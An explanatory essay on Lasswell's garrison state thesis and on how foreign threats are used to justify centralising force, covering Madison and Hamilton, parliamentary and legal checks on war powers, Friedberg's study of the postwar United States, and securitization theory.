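# The Garrison State Thesis and Foreign Threats as a Justification for Centralizing Force

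## What foreign threats have to do with force at home

The American political scientist Harold Lasswell set out the garrison state thesis in 1941. He claimed that in states under a lasting threat of war, the most powerful group may become the "specialists on violence", his term for people whose skill is organized force. Governments that face an enemy abroad, or claim to face one, often gather the power to use force into fewer hands. Some have then used that power on their own citizens, while others have armed against an enemy and stayed free. Lasswell's thesis belongs to an older and wider argument about what separates these outcomes and how a citizen could tell at the time which one is coming.

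### Who has to agree before a state uses force

States keep organized force to defend against foreign attack and to keep order at home, which means stopping violent crime, making arrests and quelling riots. James Madison listed "security against foreign danger" among "the primitive objects of civil society" in *Federalist, no. 41*, one of the essays of 1787–88 that urged Americans to adopt their Constitution. An army strong enough to repel an invader is usually strong enough to overpower the people who pay for it, so constitutional governments tend to require several people or bodies to agree before anyone raises an army or uses it.

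A *check on force* is any person or body whose refusal can stop force from going ahead, such as a court, a legislature or a soldier who will not fire. On 29 August 2013 the British House of Commons rejected a government motion for military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272. The prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the result and Britain stayed out, as the Hansard Society recounts in *Does Parliament decide on war*. No law obliged him to accept it, because the power to direct the armed forces belonged to the royal prerogative, which ministers exercise without formal parliamentary approval. The check therefore depended on ministers' willingness to ask for a vote. The Institute for Government, in *Parliamentary approval for military action*, notes that Theresa May's government struck Syrian chemical weapons facilities in April 2018 without one, and only made a statement to the House afterwards.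 The Parliament of Australia's *C. Parliamentary Library Papers*, which compare democracies, record that some governments have ignored even a written requirement for parliamentary approval, while others have sought approval that their constitutions did not demand.

Some of the oldest checks on armies work through money. James II of England enlarged his army to 30,000 men and paid them from his civil list, which was crown revenue, so he didn't need to ask Parliament for money. After the revolution that removed him, the English Bill of Rights made it unlawful to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. *Federalist No. 26* (CSAC archive, University of Wisconsin) presents this history as a precedent for Americans. The US Constitution gave Congress the power to raise armies but barred it from funding them for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that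 limit in *Federalist No. 24* (reprinted by The Great Thinkers).

*Centralizing force* means reducing the number of people or bodies whose agreement a government needs before it uses force. A state can double its army without removing any of these checks. It can also remove a check without adding soldiers. In June 2025 President Trump took command of 4,000 soldiers of the California National Guard, part-time troops who normally answer to the state's governor, and sent them into Los Angeles during protests against deportations. He no longer needed the governor's consent. A federal appeals court ruled by two to one on 23 October 2026 that the order was unlawful, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The dispute concerned unrest at home rather than a foreign enemy, but it clearly illustrates the mechanism.

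A *state of emergency* is a declared legal condition that suspends or loosens the ordinary limits on government. A government under air attack might declare one and ban public gatherings it would otherwise have to allow.

A stated reason for a power is a *pretext* if officials want the power for a different reason, or if the stated reason does not justify the power's actual scope. Suppose a minister asks for authority to open private mail to catch foreign spies. Catching spies is a pretext if the minister really wants to read the opposition's letters. It is also a pretext if the minister does want to catch spies but the authority covers everyone's mail permanently.

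### How force against citizens differs

The Trump administration contrasted fighting enemies with policing citizens when it explained to the Supreme Court why it wanted the National Guard in Chicago rather than the regular army. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* reproduces a passage in which the administration's lawyers wrote that the army's primary function is "to win wars by deploying lethal force against foreign enemies", whereas the Guard traditionally helps to keep the peace among citizens. The lawyers had an interest in stressing this, since their case depended on the army being unsuited to the task. But they could also cite a witness for the other side, a retired general, who had said that regular soldiers have "an aggressive mindset".

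International law similarly has separate rules for fighting and policing. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (2013), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on a meeting of experts, compares the two sets of rules.

| | Fighting an enemy | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevail over the enemy's armed forces | Maintain or restore public security, law and order |
| Necessity | The law presumes a need to use force against enemy fighters | Officers may use lethal force only as a last resort, to protect life |
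| Proportionality | Expected harm to civilians must not be excessive against the military advantage; the target's own life does not count | The life of the person who poses the threat counts, as well as the lives of bystanders |
| Precaution | Commanders must take care to spare civilians | Officers must plan to avoid force altogether, as far as possible |

Whether the rules for policing or for combat apply does not depend on whether police or soldiers are using force. Most of the experts rejected that test because police sometimes fight in wars and soldiers sometimes do police work. The ICRC's 2022 fact sheet *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations* applies the policing rules to both. Those rules are not stricter in every respect, since they allow tear gas and expanding bullets, which are unlawful in combat. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of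 hostilities* (2016) defends this difference by pointing to the weapons' different effects in the two settings.

How the authorities classify a person matters much more. In one of the experts' test cases, the army in a civil war finds a rebel fighter asleep at home with his family, in an area the government controls. If he is a legitimate military target, the rules of war in principle allow an attack at any time. Under the policing rules, the soldiers must arrest him if they can. Human rights bodies have sometimes applied the policing rules even to people whom the law of war would treat as targets, so the answer is open to dispute. A government that succeeds in classifying a citizen as an enemy fighter therefore removes most of the protection the last-resort rule gives.

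The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states set some rights aside "in time of public emergency which threatens the life of the nation", but the ban on arbitrary killing still applies. The UN's 1990 principles on police firearms, which are not binding, also bar officials from using political instability or any other emergency to justify departing from them.

Command differs too, because domestic law often places extra checks on the use of soldiers. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act forbids the military to execute the laws except where the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The best-known exception, the Insurrection Act, lets a president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, and in some cases of rebellion or obstruction of the law even when no state has asked. Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, describes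 the act as vague and rarely used, and the power it gives as broad but not a "blank check". Unease about using soldiers at home crosses party lines. Justice Samuel Alito sided with the president in his dissent in the Chicago case, but still wrote that the country has "traditionally been wary of using soldiers as domestic police" (Law Dork, *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort*).

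A foreign threat can change this legal position. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), Supreme Court Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that the statute behind the Chicago deployment separately lets a president call up the Guard in an "invasion" or a "rebellion". A president who could show there was an invasion would have a legal ground that street disorder alone does not provide.

### Madison's warning and the reply from defence

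James Madison gave the classic statement of the worry that preparing for foreign threats leads to tyranny at home. On 29 June 1787, the convention drafting the US Constitution was debating how to divide votes between large and small states, and Madison asked the small states to consider what would happen if the union fell apart. Teaching American History's *Friday, June 29* records his argument that each state would then fear its neighbours. The weak states would raise regular troops against sudden attack, and the rest would copy them. He argued that war gives the executive wide discretion, and that "constant apprehension of war" tends to do the same even if no war comes. He concluded that the means of defending against foreign danger "have been always the instruments of tyranny at home". As examples, he cited the Romans, whose maxim was to start a war whenever they expected a revolt, and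 the armies of Europe, which he said were "kept up under the pretext of defending" their peoples but had enslaved them.

"Always" was too strong, and Madison himself gave an exception. Britain had escaped this danger because, as an island, it needed less defence, and the kind it needed could not be used to oppress anyone on land. This suggests that the danger depends on what kind of force a threat requires.

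In the speech, the famous sentence supports a stronger union, which would spare the states from arming against one another, although by itself it reads like an argument against armies. Hamilton also argued for a stronger union that day. He said that if the union broke up, rival European powers would ally with the pieces and stir up trouble among them, and that no government could give its people tranquillity at home unless it was strong enough to make them "respectable abroad".

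Madison again gives the fullest version of this reply, in his *Federalist* essay of January 1788. He argued that a country cannot safely limit its defences unless it can also limit other countries' power to attack. When Charles VII of France set up a peacetime army in the fifteenth century, the rest of Europe followed. Madison thought that if it had not, all Europe would long since have worn "the chains of a universal monarch". On this view, a people that refuses to arm for fear of its own government may end up ruled by a foreign one. His second argument, less familiar and perhaps better, is that if a constitution forbids what self-preservation requires, the government will break it when danger comes, and every breach will set a precedent for others when there is no danger.

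Madison still warned that a standing force was dangerous, though it might be necessary. Rome's legions conquered the world, he wrote, and Rome's own liberties were their last victim. He thought the prudent course was to reduce both the need for a standing force and the danger from it. Union and an ocean would reduce the need. To reduce the danger, he relied on the two-year limit on army funding and on a navy, because a treacherous government could never use one against citizens' liberties.

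Hamilton went further in *Federalist No. 25*, also from The Great Thinkers. He argued that if an army is a dangerous weapon, it had better be in the hands the people are most likely to distrust, meaning the national government rather than the states. This argument for centralizing force to protect liberty depends on citizens continuing to watch the government. A foreign threat can weaken that vigilance, because fear of an enemy can make people less suspicious of the government that protects them.

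### Three cases of threat and power

In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 13 May 1798, reprinted by Harper's Magazine in *Madison* (2008), Madison added a reason why foreign danger in particular lends itself to abuse. He wrote that a government can conceal or disclose foreign affairs in whatever parts, and at whatever times, suit its purposes, and that the public is less able to judge them than anything else. Perhaps, he wrote, it is a universal truth that liberty at home is lost to precautions against danger "real or pretended from abroad".

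"Real or pretended" covers several different situations, which the following invented example separates.

- *A real threat and a proportionate power.* A hostile neighbour masses troops on the border. The legislature votes money for extra divisions there, for two years.
- *A real threat and an excessive power.* The neighbour and its troops are the same, but the government also obtains authority to jail newspaper editors without trial, with no end date.
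- *An invented threat.* There are no troops. Ministers have made up the report, and they obtain the divisions or the jailing power on the strength of it.

Much of the confusion in public argument comes from treating the middle case as one of the others. A government proves that the neighbour's troops exist and considers the matter settled, although the troops have nothing to do with the editors it jailed. Its critics see the editors in jail and conclude that the troops are invented. Whether the threat is real and whether it justifies the scope of the power are separate questions, and any serious test for pretext has to cover both.

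Real events can fall between the three. Officials may sincerely believe a false report, which is a mistake rather than an invention, but they take just as much power because of it. They may exaggerate a danger that exists. Or they may provoke one. Following the Roman maxim produced real enemies with armies, so a citizen who checked would have found that the war was genuine.

### The steps from threat to lasting power

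The process that worried Madison has a usual order, and it can break down at any point.

1. *Threat claim.* Officials present an enemy as a grave danger. The claim may fail on the evidence, though false claims also get through. In the autumn of 2025 an appeals panel sided with the administration over troops in Portland, Oregon, partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false, according to the Los Angeles Times.
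2. *Consent.* Voters, legislators or officers accept that the danger warrants exceptional measures, a process that scholars call securitization. The Commons withheld consent in 2013.
3. *Legal power.* A statute, a decree or a court's reading of an old law gives the government what it asked for. In December 2025 the Supreme Court stopped the Chicago deployment here, in a preliminary ruling. The president had to be "unable" to execute the laws with the regular military before he could call up the Guard under the provision he had used, and he had identified no authority to use the military for that purpose in the first place.
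4. *Forces redirected inward.* The government turns units, weapons or methods meant for the enemy on its own population. Soldiers may refuse. The equipment may also be useless for the job, as Madison thought warships were.
5. *Dissent relabelled.* Officials describe domestic opponents as part of the foreign enemy, and the opponents lose the protections of citizens. The label may not hold if courts or the public insist on its ordinary meaning. The Los Angeles case involved a related label: the appeals court refused to stretch "rebellion" to definitions that could have covered peaceful protest.
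6. *Power retained.* The danger passes and the government keeps the power. Expiry dates such as the two-year limit on army money force it to ask again.

The order of the steps can vary, and a step that fails late may not undo much. In June 2025, judges gave the president's assessment great deference and let the Los Angeles deployment go ahead. The troops received orders to leave that December. About ten months later, in October 2026, the same judges ruled against the deployment, finding that his claim of a rebellion "did not reflect a colorable assessment within a range of honest judgment".

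## Lasswell's garrison state and whether it came true

Lasswell feared that soldiers would become the rulers, whereas Madison had feared that rulers would turn an army on the people. In *The Garrison State*, written in 1941 while German aircraft were bombing British cities, Lasswell described a modern industrial society led by specialists on violence. He thought no such state existed yet. Military dictators ruled some less industrial countries, but they had only borrowed pieces of modern technology. The great powers gave their armies enormous scope in emergencies, but he did not count that, because a garrison state also needs some permanence and public acceptance.

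### From air raids to rule by soldiers

Lasswell's argument starts from aerial bombing. In earlier wars, soldiers took the physical risk while people at home stayed fairly safe. Aircraft removed much of that difference, and Lasswell noted that civilian casualties might at times exceed military ones. He called this spread of risk to the whole population the "socialization of danger". The whole population also works to supply the war, so the country comes to resemble one large technical enterprise, and whoever directs the fighting has a reason to take an interest in everything else in the country.

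Leaders of such a society judge every change by how it affects the society's ability to fight. For instance, they might ask whether a new housing scheme would keep munitions workers healthy and close to their factories. To answer such questions, officers need to know how production works and how workers think. Lasswell therefore expected them to learn the skills of civilian managers, including personnel work and public relations. He saw a seeming paradox in soldiers becoming more preoccupied with skills unrelated to violence as they gained power.

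They would need those skills because an industrial economy is easy to sabotage. Modern production also divides people among thousands of specialized jobs, which give them different outlooks and loyalties. Lasswell thought leaders could reduce these differences but not eliminate them. A military government would therefore have to persuade its people as well as frighten them. Because it would depend on their cooperation, they would have some power over it, though automated force could reduce that power.

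Lasswell gave less argument for the last step, in which power concentrates. He expected government to absorb all organized activity and put a single head in charge at each level. Existing rulers would choose their successors, mainly from the officer corps. But a society under threat could get people who understand both war and industry by teaching civilians about war instead of teaching soldiers about industry. The political scientist Michael Desch later predicted that foreign threats would strengthen civilian control of armies. Lasswell himself expected military and civilian skills to merge, and he asked whether "civilianizing" the ruling elite would reduce the harm to people.

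### Why Lasswell denied making a forecast

Lasswell called the garrison state a "developmental construct", meaning an imagined picture of a whole future society, guided by careful study of the past. This differs from projecting a single trend, such as population growth. A researcher can hold several constructs at once and assign a probability to each. Lasswell wrote that his own was "no dogmatic forecast", that the garrison state was not inevitable, and that other pictures of the future might be just as likely.

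Lasswell intended the idea of the garrison state to help scholars decide what to study first. An anthropologist who expects a small society to disappear will record its customs while that is still possible. In the same way, Lasswell thought that a social scientist who values democracy should first study whatever affects its survival. He wanted data on which skills were dominant among ruling groups in different countries, and case studies of attempts to civilianize soldiers, including failed ones.

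The disclaimer protects Lasswell only in part. He also called the garrison state "a picture of the probable", wrote most of the article in the future tense, and suggested that such states would probably appear first in Japan, then in Germany, Russia and the United States. If nothing like the garrison state appeared anywhere, that would be evidence against the probability he gave it, but not decisive evidence, because he named no date. He also hoped that friends of democracy would work to defer the outcome, so its absence could mean that they had heeded his warning.

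### What he expected inside

Elections would give way to plebiscites, in which the public approves what its rulers put before it. Lasswell thought elections help people form and express opinions, whereas plebiscites encourage only unanimous displays of feeling. Rulers would abolish rival parties, leaving one party or none. They would also abolish legislatures. A large consultative body might survive, but it would meet briefly each year, hear ceremonial speeches and ratify decisions the leadership had already made.

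Here Lasswell distinguished *authority*, meaning who is formally expected to decide, from *control*, meaning who has effective power. In the 2013 Syria vote, for example, the House of Commons had control without authority. Lasswell used the distinction to separate two uses of the word "democracy". In "instrumental" democracy, many people share both authority and control, while in "mystic" democracy, a few people hold both and speak in the name of everyone. He expected garrison states to keep the mystic kind, so a dictator might celebrate democracy and sneer at majority voting as a mechanical device.

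Everyone would have to work, and since all work would be public work, refusing a job would be a breach of military discipline. People who did not fit in would have to obey or die. Unskilled manual workers, whom factories and armies needed less and less, would suffer most, along with members of rival elites who had come under suspicion. Lasswell thought that the sight of forced labour gangs would also discipline those who watched. People raised to suppress any urge to disobey would find the gangs disturbing and relieve their discomfort by deciding that the prisoners must be guilty.

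Other parts of Lasswell's picture are less grim. Incomes would become somewhat more equal, because rulers who ask everyone to share the danger have to keep up morale. The state would also be less rigid than ancient military states, because scientists and engineers would keep proposing new methods and impersonal tests could show which ones improved fighting power.

The rulers would nonetheless hold back consumer goods. They would depend on war scares to keep people willing to go without, but Lasswell thought that scares eventually lose their value if they never end in violence. The rulers would then feel a need for actual bloodletting. On this account, they need the foreign threat whether or not it is real, and may provoke a real one when an invented one stops working. But Lasswell also thought a war might force the best-paid officers to accept more equal incomes, so they might prefer parades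 to battles.

### How the thesis changed

Lasswell first used the idea in *Sino-Japanese crisis* (1937), an article about the conflict between China and Japan whose subtitle set the garrison state against the "civilian state". By 1941 he was contrasting the soldier's skill with that of the businessman, whom he called a specialist on bargaining, and had broadened the idea into a picture of where the world might be going. Lasswell's *Essays on the Garrison State* (1997), a posthumous collection, includes both pieces along with "The Garrison State Hypothesis Today", his 1962 restatement. In that title he called the idea a hypothesis, which invites testing in a way that a research planner's picture of the future does not. He also now counted police as well as soldiers among those who might dominate.

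The more important change concerned democracy. According to Fitch's summary in *The Garrison State in America* (1985), a modern garrison state in the revised version would keep many of the outward forms of democracy while effective power passed to military officers and "militarized civilians". Elected bodies might therefore keep authority without control, whereas in the 1941 version the supreme ruler and his council were to hold both.

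This revision made the thesis harder to refute. Anyone can check whether a country still has competing parties and a working legislature, and by that test the postwar United States was not the state Lasswell had described in 1941. Under the revised version, having parties and a legislature is only weak evidence against the thesis, and an observer has to find out who prevails in decisions that officials often make in secret. Without an independent test of who counts as a "militarized civilian", a critic can also apply the term to any politician who favours a large army.

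The revision was more than a way to rescue a failed idea, however. Lasswell had already distinguished authority from control in 1941, and governments with empty elections do exist. The revised thesis can also still be tested. If elected leaders often refuse what officers and security agencies want, and the refusals hold, then control has not passed to them. Testing this requires records of many disagreements over many years, and some of those records remain secret for decades.

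### Why the United States did not become an armed camp

Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) makes the most sustained argument that the United States did not become a garrison state. It begins with the historian Charles Tilly's account of how European rulers built stronger tax systems and bureaucracies to pay for larger armies. America's distance from its rivals spared it the need for such armies until the 1940s. When the need arose, beliefs and institutions dating from the founding worked against a strong central state.

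Friedberg examines how the United States created military power between 1945 and about 1961, looking at how it raised money and manpower and how it directed resources into arms production, military research and the industries that support defence. He compares what happened with proposals that had serious support and a real chance of adoption. He finds that in every case the main alternatives would have demanded more of society and produced a more intrusive central government.

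Without domestic opposition, Americans might have had higher taxes, economic controls, central industrial planning, and weapons from public factories rather than private firms, according to the Claremont Review of Books' account of Friedberg's findings. The government did conscript men, which Friedberg counts as an expansion of the state, but he concludes that domestic opposition limited that expansion too.

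Friedberg gives two main reasons why the more demanding plans lost. The Constitution divides power between Congress and the president, which gave opponents several places to block a plan. They could also damage a proposal by calling it "statist", fairly or not. Friedberg insists that the belief in limited government was often sincere, and that it restrained senior officials who might elsewhere have been the keenest state-builders. But he acknowledges that some opponents only wanted to protect their own interests, and that many southern Democrats who spoke up for states' rights were also racists.

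The political scientist Stephen Krasner offered a rival explanation. He argued that nuclear weapons let even a weak government field the world's most formidable military force, so Washington had no need to mobilize society as past wars had required. Friedberg replies that other responses to nuclear weapons were also logical and had powerful backers, and that the Soviet Union had the same weapons and responded very differently. The Soviet comparison shows that nuclear weapons don't force a government to limit its power. But because the Soviet state was already highly centralized when it acquired them, the comparison doesn't show that Americans could have resisted the heavier plans without nuclear weapons.

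Friedberg and his critics differ partly because they compare the American state with different baselines. He accepts that it was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but thinks people who stop there miss how much bigger it could have become. In a passage from *A Cross of Iron* that the Claremont Review of Books quotes, the historian Michael Hogan agrees that the outcome could have been much worse but still lists the harms, among them military influence in civilian affairs and "an increasingly imperial presidency". Hogan's complaint about the presidency bears on Lasswell's question more directly than tax rates do, because a government can leave its factories in private hands and still let one person decide when to use force.

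American leaders also used the fear of a garrison state to argue for fighting abroad. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (2021) traces this argument through several administrations. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson told an audience in St. Louis that a country outside the League of Nations would need a great standing army and military training for every man, and could not stay free under military orders. Lewis Douglas, Franklin Roosevelt's former budget director, later warned that retreating from the struggle against the Axis powers would mean establishing "a totalitarian state at home". The Truman administration used similar reasoning in 1950 to defend containing the Soviet Union. These leaders accepted some temporary militarization in the hope of preventing it from becoming permanent. Their choices make it impossible to test Lasswell's thesis cleanly, because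 these policies were partly attempts to prevent what he described.

### The agencies that grew out of sight

Friedberg deliberately focuses on how the government turned national resources into military strength. He sets aside the overall size and organization of the federal government, as well as the Cold War's effects on domestic politics and law. His test therefore largely leaves out intelligence and surveillance agencies, which are the strongest evidence against his conclusion.

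Sylvan and Thornton (2016), in *A Farewell to Argument*, point out that American spending on foreign intelligence fell only slightly in the 1990s, between the Cold War and the war on terror, and stayed 80 per cent above its 1980 level. They attribute the long-term growth of security agencies mainly to fear and organizational inertia. A bureaucracy tends to outlive its original purpose, and leaders can then use it to respond to new problems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, President George W. Bush gave the CIA, the main American foreign intelligence agency, the job of hunting, imprisoning and interrogating suspects around the world.

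Exposure did little to reverse this growth. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the National Security Agency was intercepting communications. Two years later Congress passed what Sylvan and Thornton call a mild reform, which required the agency to get a court's permission to obtain certain telephone records from the phone companies, instead of keeping the records itself. Michael Hayden, a former head of the agency, was delighted that the reform went no further, saying, "And this is it after two years? Cool!"

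Anti-statist beliefs restrained taxes and factory controls better than they restrained these agencies, possibly because people feel a tax or a draft notice but rarely feel a secret budget. They also can't campaign against a programme they have never heard of. Legislators can find out more, but may not want to. Sylvan and Thornton recount that when the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, offered to brief Senator John Stennis on a coming operation, Stennis replied, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me". Stennis had the authority to ask questions but gave up the control that the answers might have brought. This is close to what Lasswell expected in 1962, except that an elected politician gave the power away willingly.

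### Attempts to measure it

Fitch tried to measure the conditions for a garrison state rather than the garrison state itself. He assumed that one could not emerge unless people strongly expected violence and had a clear enemy in mind, although these conditions might not be enough. He analysed the content of presidents' State of the Union messages since 1946 and public opinion surveys. He found a new "cold war" beginning in 1977, with a strong sense of threat, frequent references to aggression and violence, and heavy emphasis on the Soviet Union as the enemy.

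Fitch thought this period might be more dangerous than the first Cold War because Americans no longer agreed about foreign policy after Vietnam, and their disagreement could strain relations between civilians and the military. The Cold War ended within about six years, with Congress and competitive elections still in place. That doesn't refute Fitch, who claimed only that the danger of an attempt might be greater. His method is also limited because a president's speeches reflect what the president wants people to fear as well as what they do fear, though he partly addressed this by using surveys.

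David Sylvan, a political scientist in Geneva, later led a much larger project on the opposite worry, that politicians agree too much. The Graduate Institute's *Garrison State Project* set out to compare seven democracies over almost 70 years, including large and small countries, neutrals and members of alliances, and countries with and without colonies. It used the term "garrison state" for a developed democracy whose security organizations grow, do more and face less and less oversight, which is a much looser definition than Lasswell's in 1941.

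Sylvan's team could not measure the agencies directly because governments hide their budgets and classify their records. Instead, the team looked for growing agreement among legislators, reasoning that agencies can keep expanding over decades only if politicians from rival parties come to accept them. Votes seem to show such a change. The US Senate approved aid to Greece and Turkey by 67 to 23 in 1947, and passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, by 98 to 1 in 2001. But the team studied speeches rather than votes, because legislators can vote the same way for different reasons, or vote differently while sharing the same picture of the enemy.

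Sylvan and Thornton planned to take two debates from each of three periods in each country, one on national security and one on another foreign policy matter. That would make 42 debates, with 20 to 60 speeches in each. The method has four main steps for each speech.

1. A researcher paraphrases the speech and then summarizes each paragraph.
2. The researcher lists the reasons the speaker gives for voting one way or the other, and links those that support one another into chains.
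3. The researcher marks reasons that appear only once, so that they count for less than the ones the speaker repeats.
4. The team compares speeches in pairs and scores how far their reasons overlap, both between the two sides of the debate and within each side.

In a 35-minute speech on conscription in 1947, the British Conservative Oliver Stanley repeated only one chain of reasons. He argued that the House should support the bill because its opponents were playing politics, and that they were playing politics because conscription, contrary to what they claimed, was not fundamentally a Conservative idea. Colleagues checked each researcher's work, but no second person independently paraphrased the same speeches, which Sylvan and Thornton admit is not ideal.

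If they are right, agreement should rise over the decades in security debates but not in the others. In 2016 they had coded about a quarter of the material and had no scores to report, but their early impression was that agreement had grown. In debates from the first years of the Cold War, the two sides had little common ground, and each was sharply split. In West Germany in 1952, many opponents of a European defence treaty denied that the Soviet Union threatened the country. In 1991, opponents of the first Gulf War accepted that Iraq threatened its neighbours and argued only that this did not justify military action. The project ran until 2019, and in its description of the project the Graduate Institute still says only that, if Lasswell was right, concern over national security is eroding democratic government in the long term.

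The German comparison also shows why scores alone could not explain legislators' agreement. The score would be the same whether legislators agreed because an enemy had just attacked someone or because officials had stopped them from hearing anything else. By 1991 Iraq had already invaded Kuwait, whereas people could reasonably doubt that the Soviets would attack West Germany, so some of the growth in agreement may reflect a threat that was easier to see. Comparing security debates with other foreign policy debates does not remove this problem, because the other debates involve no enemy whose actions could become clearer.

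## How declaring an existential threat wins consent to exceptional measures

Securitization theory, which scholars in Copenhagen developed from the late 1980s, offers an explanation of how people reach the kind of agreement about an enemy that Sylvan looked for. *Securitization* is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that permits exceptional measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces the theory to a debate over the meaning of "security", which scholars had traditionally understood as a state's military capacity to defend itself against outside threats.

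### How words can do things

The theory starts from the work of the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued in lectures in 1955 that some utterances change the world instead of describing it. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, quote two of his examples: "I do", said at a wedding, and "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother", written in a will. Neither sentence is true or false, but either can fail to take effect if the circumstances are wrong, for example if a wedding guest says "I do" instead of the bride or groom.

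Austin also separated what speakers do in saying something, such as warn or promise, from the effects of saying it, such as fear or agreement. A speaker can therefore warn people without frightening them. Much of the later argument about securitization is about whether a claim about security more closely resembles the act or the effect.

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver applied Austin's idea to the word "security" in a 1989 working paper and a 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. In the chapter, he argued that a state representative who calls something a security problem "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". The claim rests on the idea that survival has to come first, because every other political question becomes irrelevant if the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit. Wæver took this logic from war, where a side that holds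 back for political reasons may lose both the battle and its political aims. Officials can make the same argument about trade or migration, where no army is involved.

For that reason, Wæver distrusted the trend of calling more and more problems security problems. Campaigners hoped the label would win attention for the environment, for example, but he thought it would also bring in the state and the habit of looking for an enemy. He thought ruling elites benefited, and wrote that pressing them for fundamental change is like playing against an opponent who can change the rules at any time.

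Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a full theory with five main terms in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

- The *securitizing actor* is whoever presents the issue as a threat. This is often a political leader, but it can be a bureaucracy or a pressure group.
- The *referent object* is the thing whose survival the actor says is at stake, such as the state or the nation.
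- The *securitizing move* is the attempt to present the issue as an existential threat.
- The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the move needs.
- An *exceptional measure* is an action outside the normal bounds of political procedure, such as detention without trial.

The actor first claims that a danger threatens a referent object and that ordinary methods will not save it. The actor then asks for an exceptional measure, or for the freedom to choose one. An audience that accepts the claim tolerates breaches of rules it would otherwise expect the actor to obey. If the audience refuses, the actor has made a securitizing move but has not achieved securitization, as when South Korea's legislature voted down a declaration of martial law in December 2024.

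The 1998 book lists three conditions that help a move succeed. First, the speaker must claim that something has to survive and that there is no time for the usual procedure. A minister who says only that foreign spying is a growing concern has not asked anyone to set a rule aside. Second, the speaker's standing matters, because people who would ignore a stranger's warning of invasion may believe a general's. The third condition concerns the threat itself, and McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, describes it as the threat's historical resonance. For example, a country that has suffered one invasion needs less persuading about the next. The claim doesn't have to be true to meet these conditions, although a visible army on the border helps.

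### The American case for new powers in 2001

President George W. Bush addressed Congress on 20 September 2001, nine days after the terrorist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. His speech contains each part of a securitizing move.

| Bush's words | Part of the move |
|---|---|
| "enemies of freedom committed an act of war against our country" | Names the threat, and classes it as war rather than crime |
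| "a threat to our way of life" | Names the referent object, which is much larger than the people and buildings attacked |
| "except for one Sunday in 1941" | Attaches the threat to the memory of Pearl Harbor |
| "before they act" | Gives the reason for urgency: the state must learn terrorists' plans in advance |
| "additional tools it needs to track down terror here at home" | Asks for new powers for law enforcement |

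Bush had the standing of a president and commander in chief. He spoke to one audience in the House chamber and another watching on television.

Congress had already granted the largest power on 14 September, when it authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined had planned or aided the attacks, or had harboured the people responsible. The Senate passed the measure by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. But Congress gave less than the White House had asked for. The first draft would also have let the president act to deter and pre-empt future terrorism or aggression by anyone, connected to 11 September or not. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later recalled that minutes before the vote the administration tried to add the words "in the United States" to the passage on force. He refused the change, which by his account would have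 given the White House a claim to wartime authority at home.

The Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, followed in October. The House passed it by 357 to 66, and the Senate then passed it almost unanimously. Here too Congress changed the proposal before approving it. The administration had wanted to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge, but Congress generally required it to charge them or begin deporting them within seven days. Congress also set several of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005.

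The theory usually describes an audience as accepting or refusing, which fits this bargaining badly. Congress accepted the threat almost without dissent but still argued about the scope of the measures. Citizens who want to limit a power may therefore do better to contest its terms than to deny a danger everyone has just seen.

Congress authorized force six days before Bush delivered the speech, which also casts doubt on how much effect the speech had. Official language may still have shaped the vote, since Bush had called the attacks acts of war as early as 12 September. But most Americans had also watched the towers fall. McDonald cites the political scientist Michael Williams, who argues that those television pictures were central to how Americans came to see the threat. Pictures are hard to fit into a theory based on speech, because broadcasters who show them are not usually asking for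 emergency powers, and viewers can draw different conclusions from the same footage.

### Whose agreement counts

The founders of securitization theory never quite settled whether calling something a security problem is enough to make it one. In 1995 Wæver wrote that a declaration by elites is, by definition, what makes an issue a security problem. In their 1998 book, he and his co-authors held that an issue is securitized only when the audience accepts it as such. In *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007), Stritzel found both views on a single page of that book, which says that the utterance itself is the act and also describes a process of building a shared understanding. He argued that these are two different theories. In the first, the words can create the speaker's authority. In the second, which Stritzel prefers, the words work because of the speaker's existing position and a context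 that listeners already know.

The Belgian political scientist Thierry Balzacq also gave the audience a more active role. He called securitization a "situated interactive activity", meaning its success depends on the setting and the relative power of those involved. In Austin's terms, he and Stritzel treat a claim about security as closer to persuading than to promising. Their view is more convincing where the audience can refuse. In 2013 the House of Commons heard the prime minister's case for military action in Syria and voted against it, which would be hard to explain if his words alone were enough.

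The theory is harder to apply to dictatorships. Stritzel asks whether a model of speaker and audience suits a country whose people cannot safely object. Counting silence as acceptance means treating fear of the government as consent. If silence does not count, the audience that matters may be a few generals whose cooperation the dictator needs.

Even in democracies, researchers have trouble establishing that an audience has accepted a claim. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, calls the 1998 test vague because it requires only that the threat gain enough "resonance" for emergency measures to be justifiable. Some researchers look for a change of policy instead. That invites a circular argument, in which they infer the audience's agreement from the policy and then use that agreement to explain the policy.

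The review suggests looking for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers the actor to proceed. It draws on work by the political scientist Paul Roe, who separates moral support from formal support. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win public support for invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead with formal support alone.

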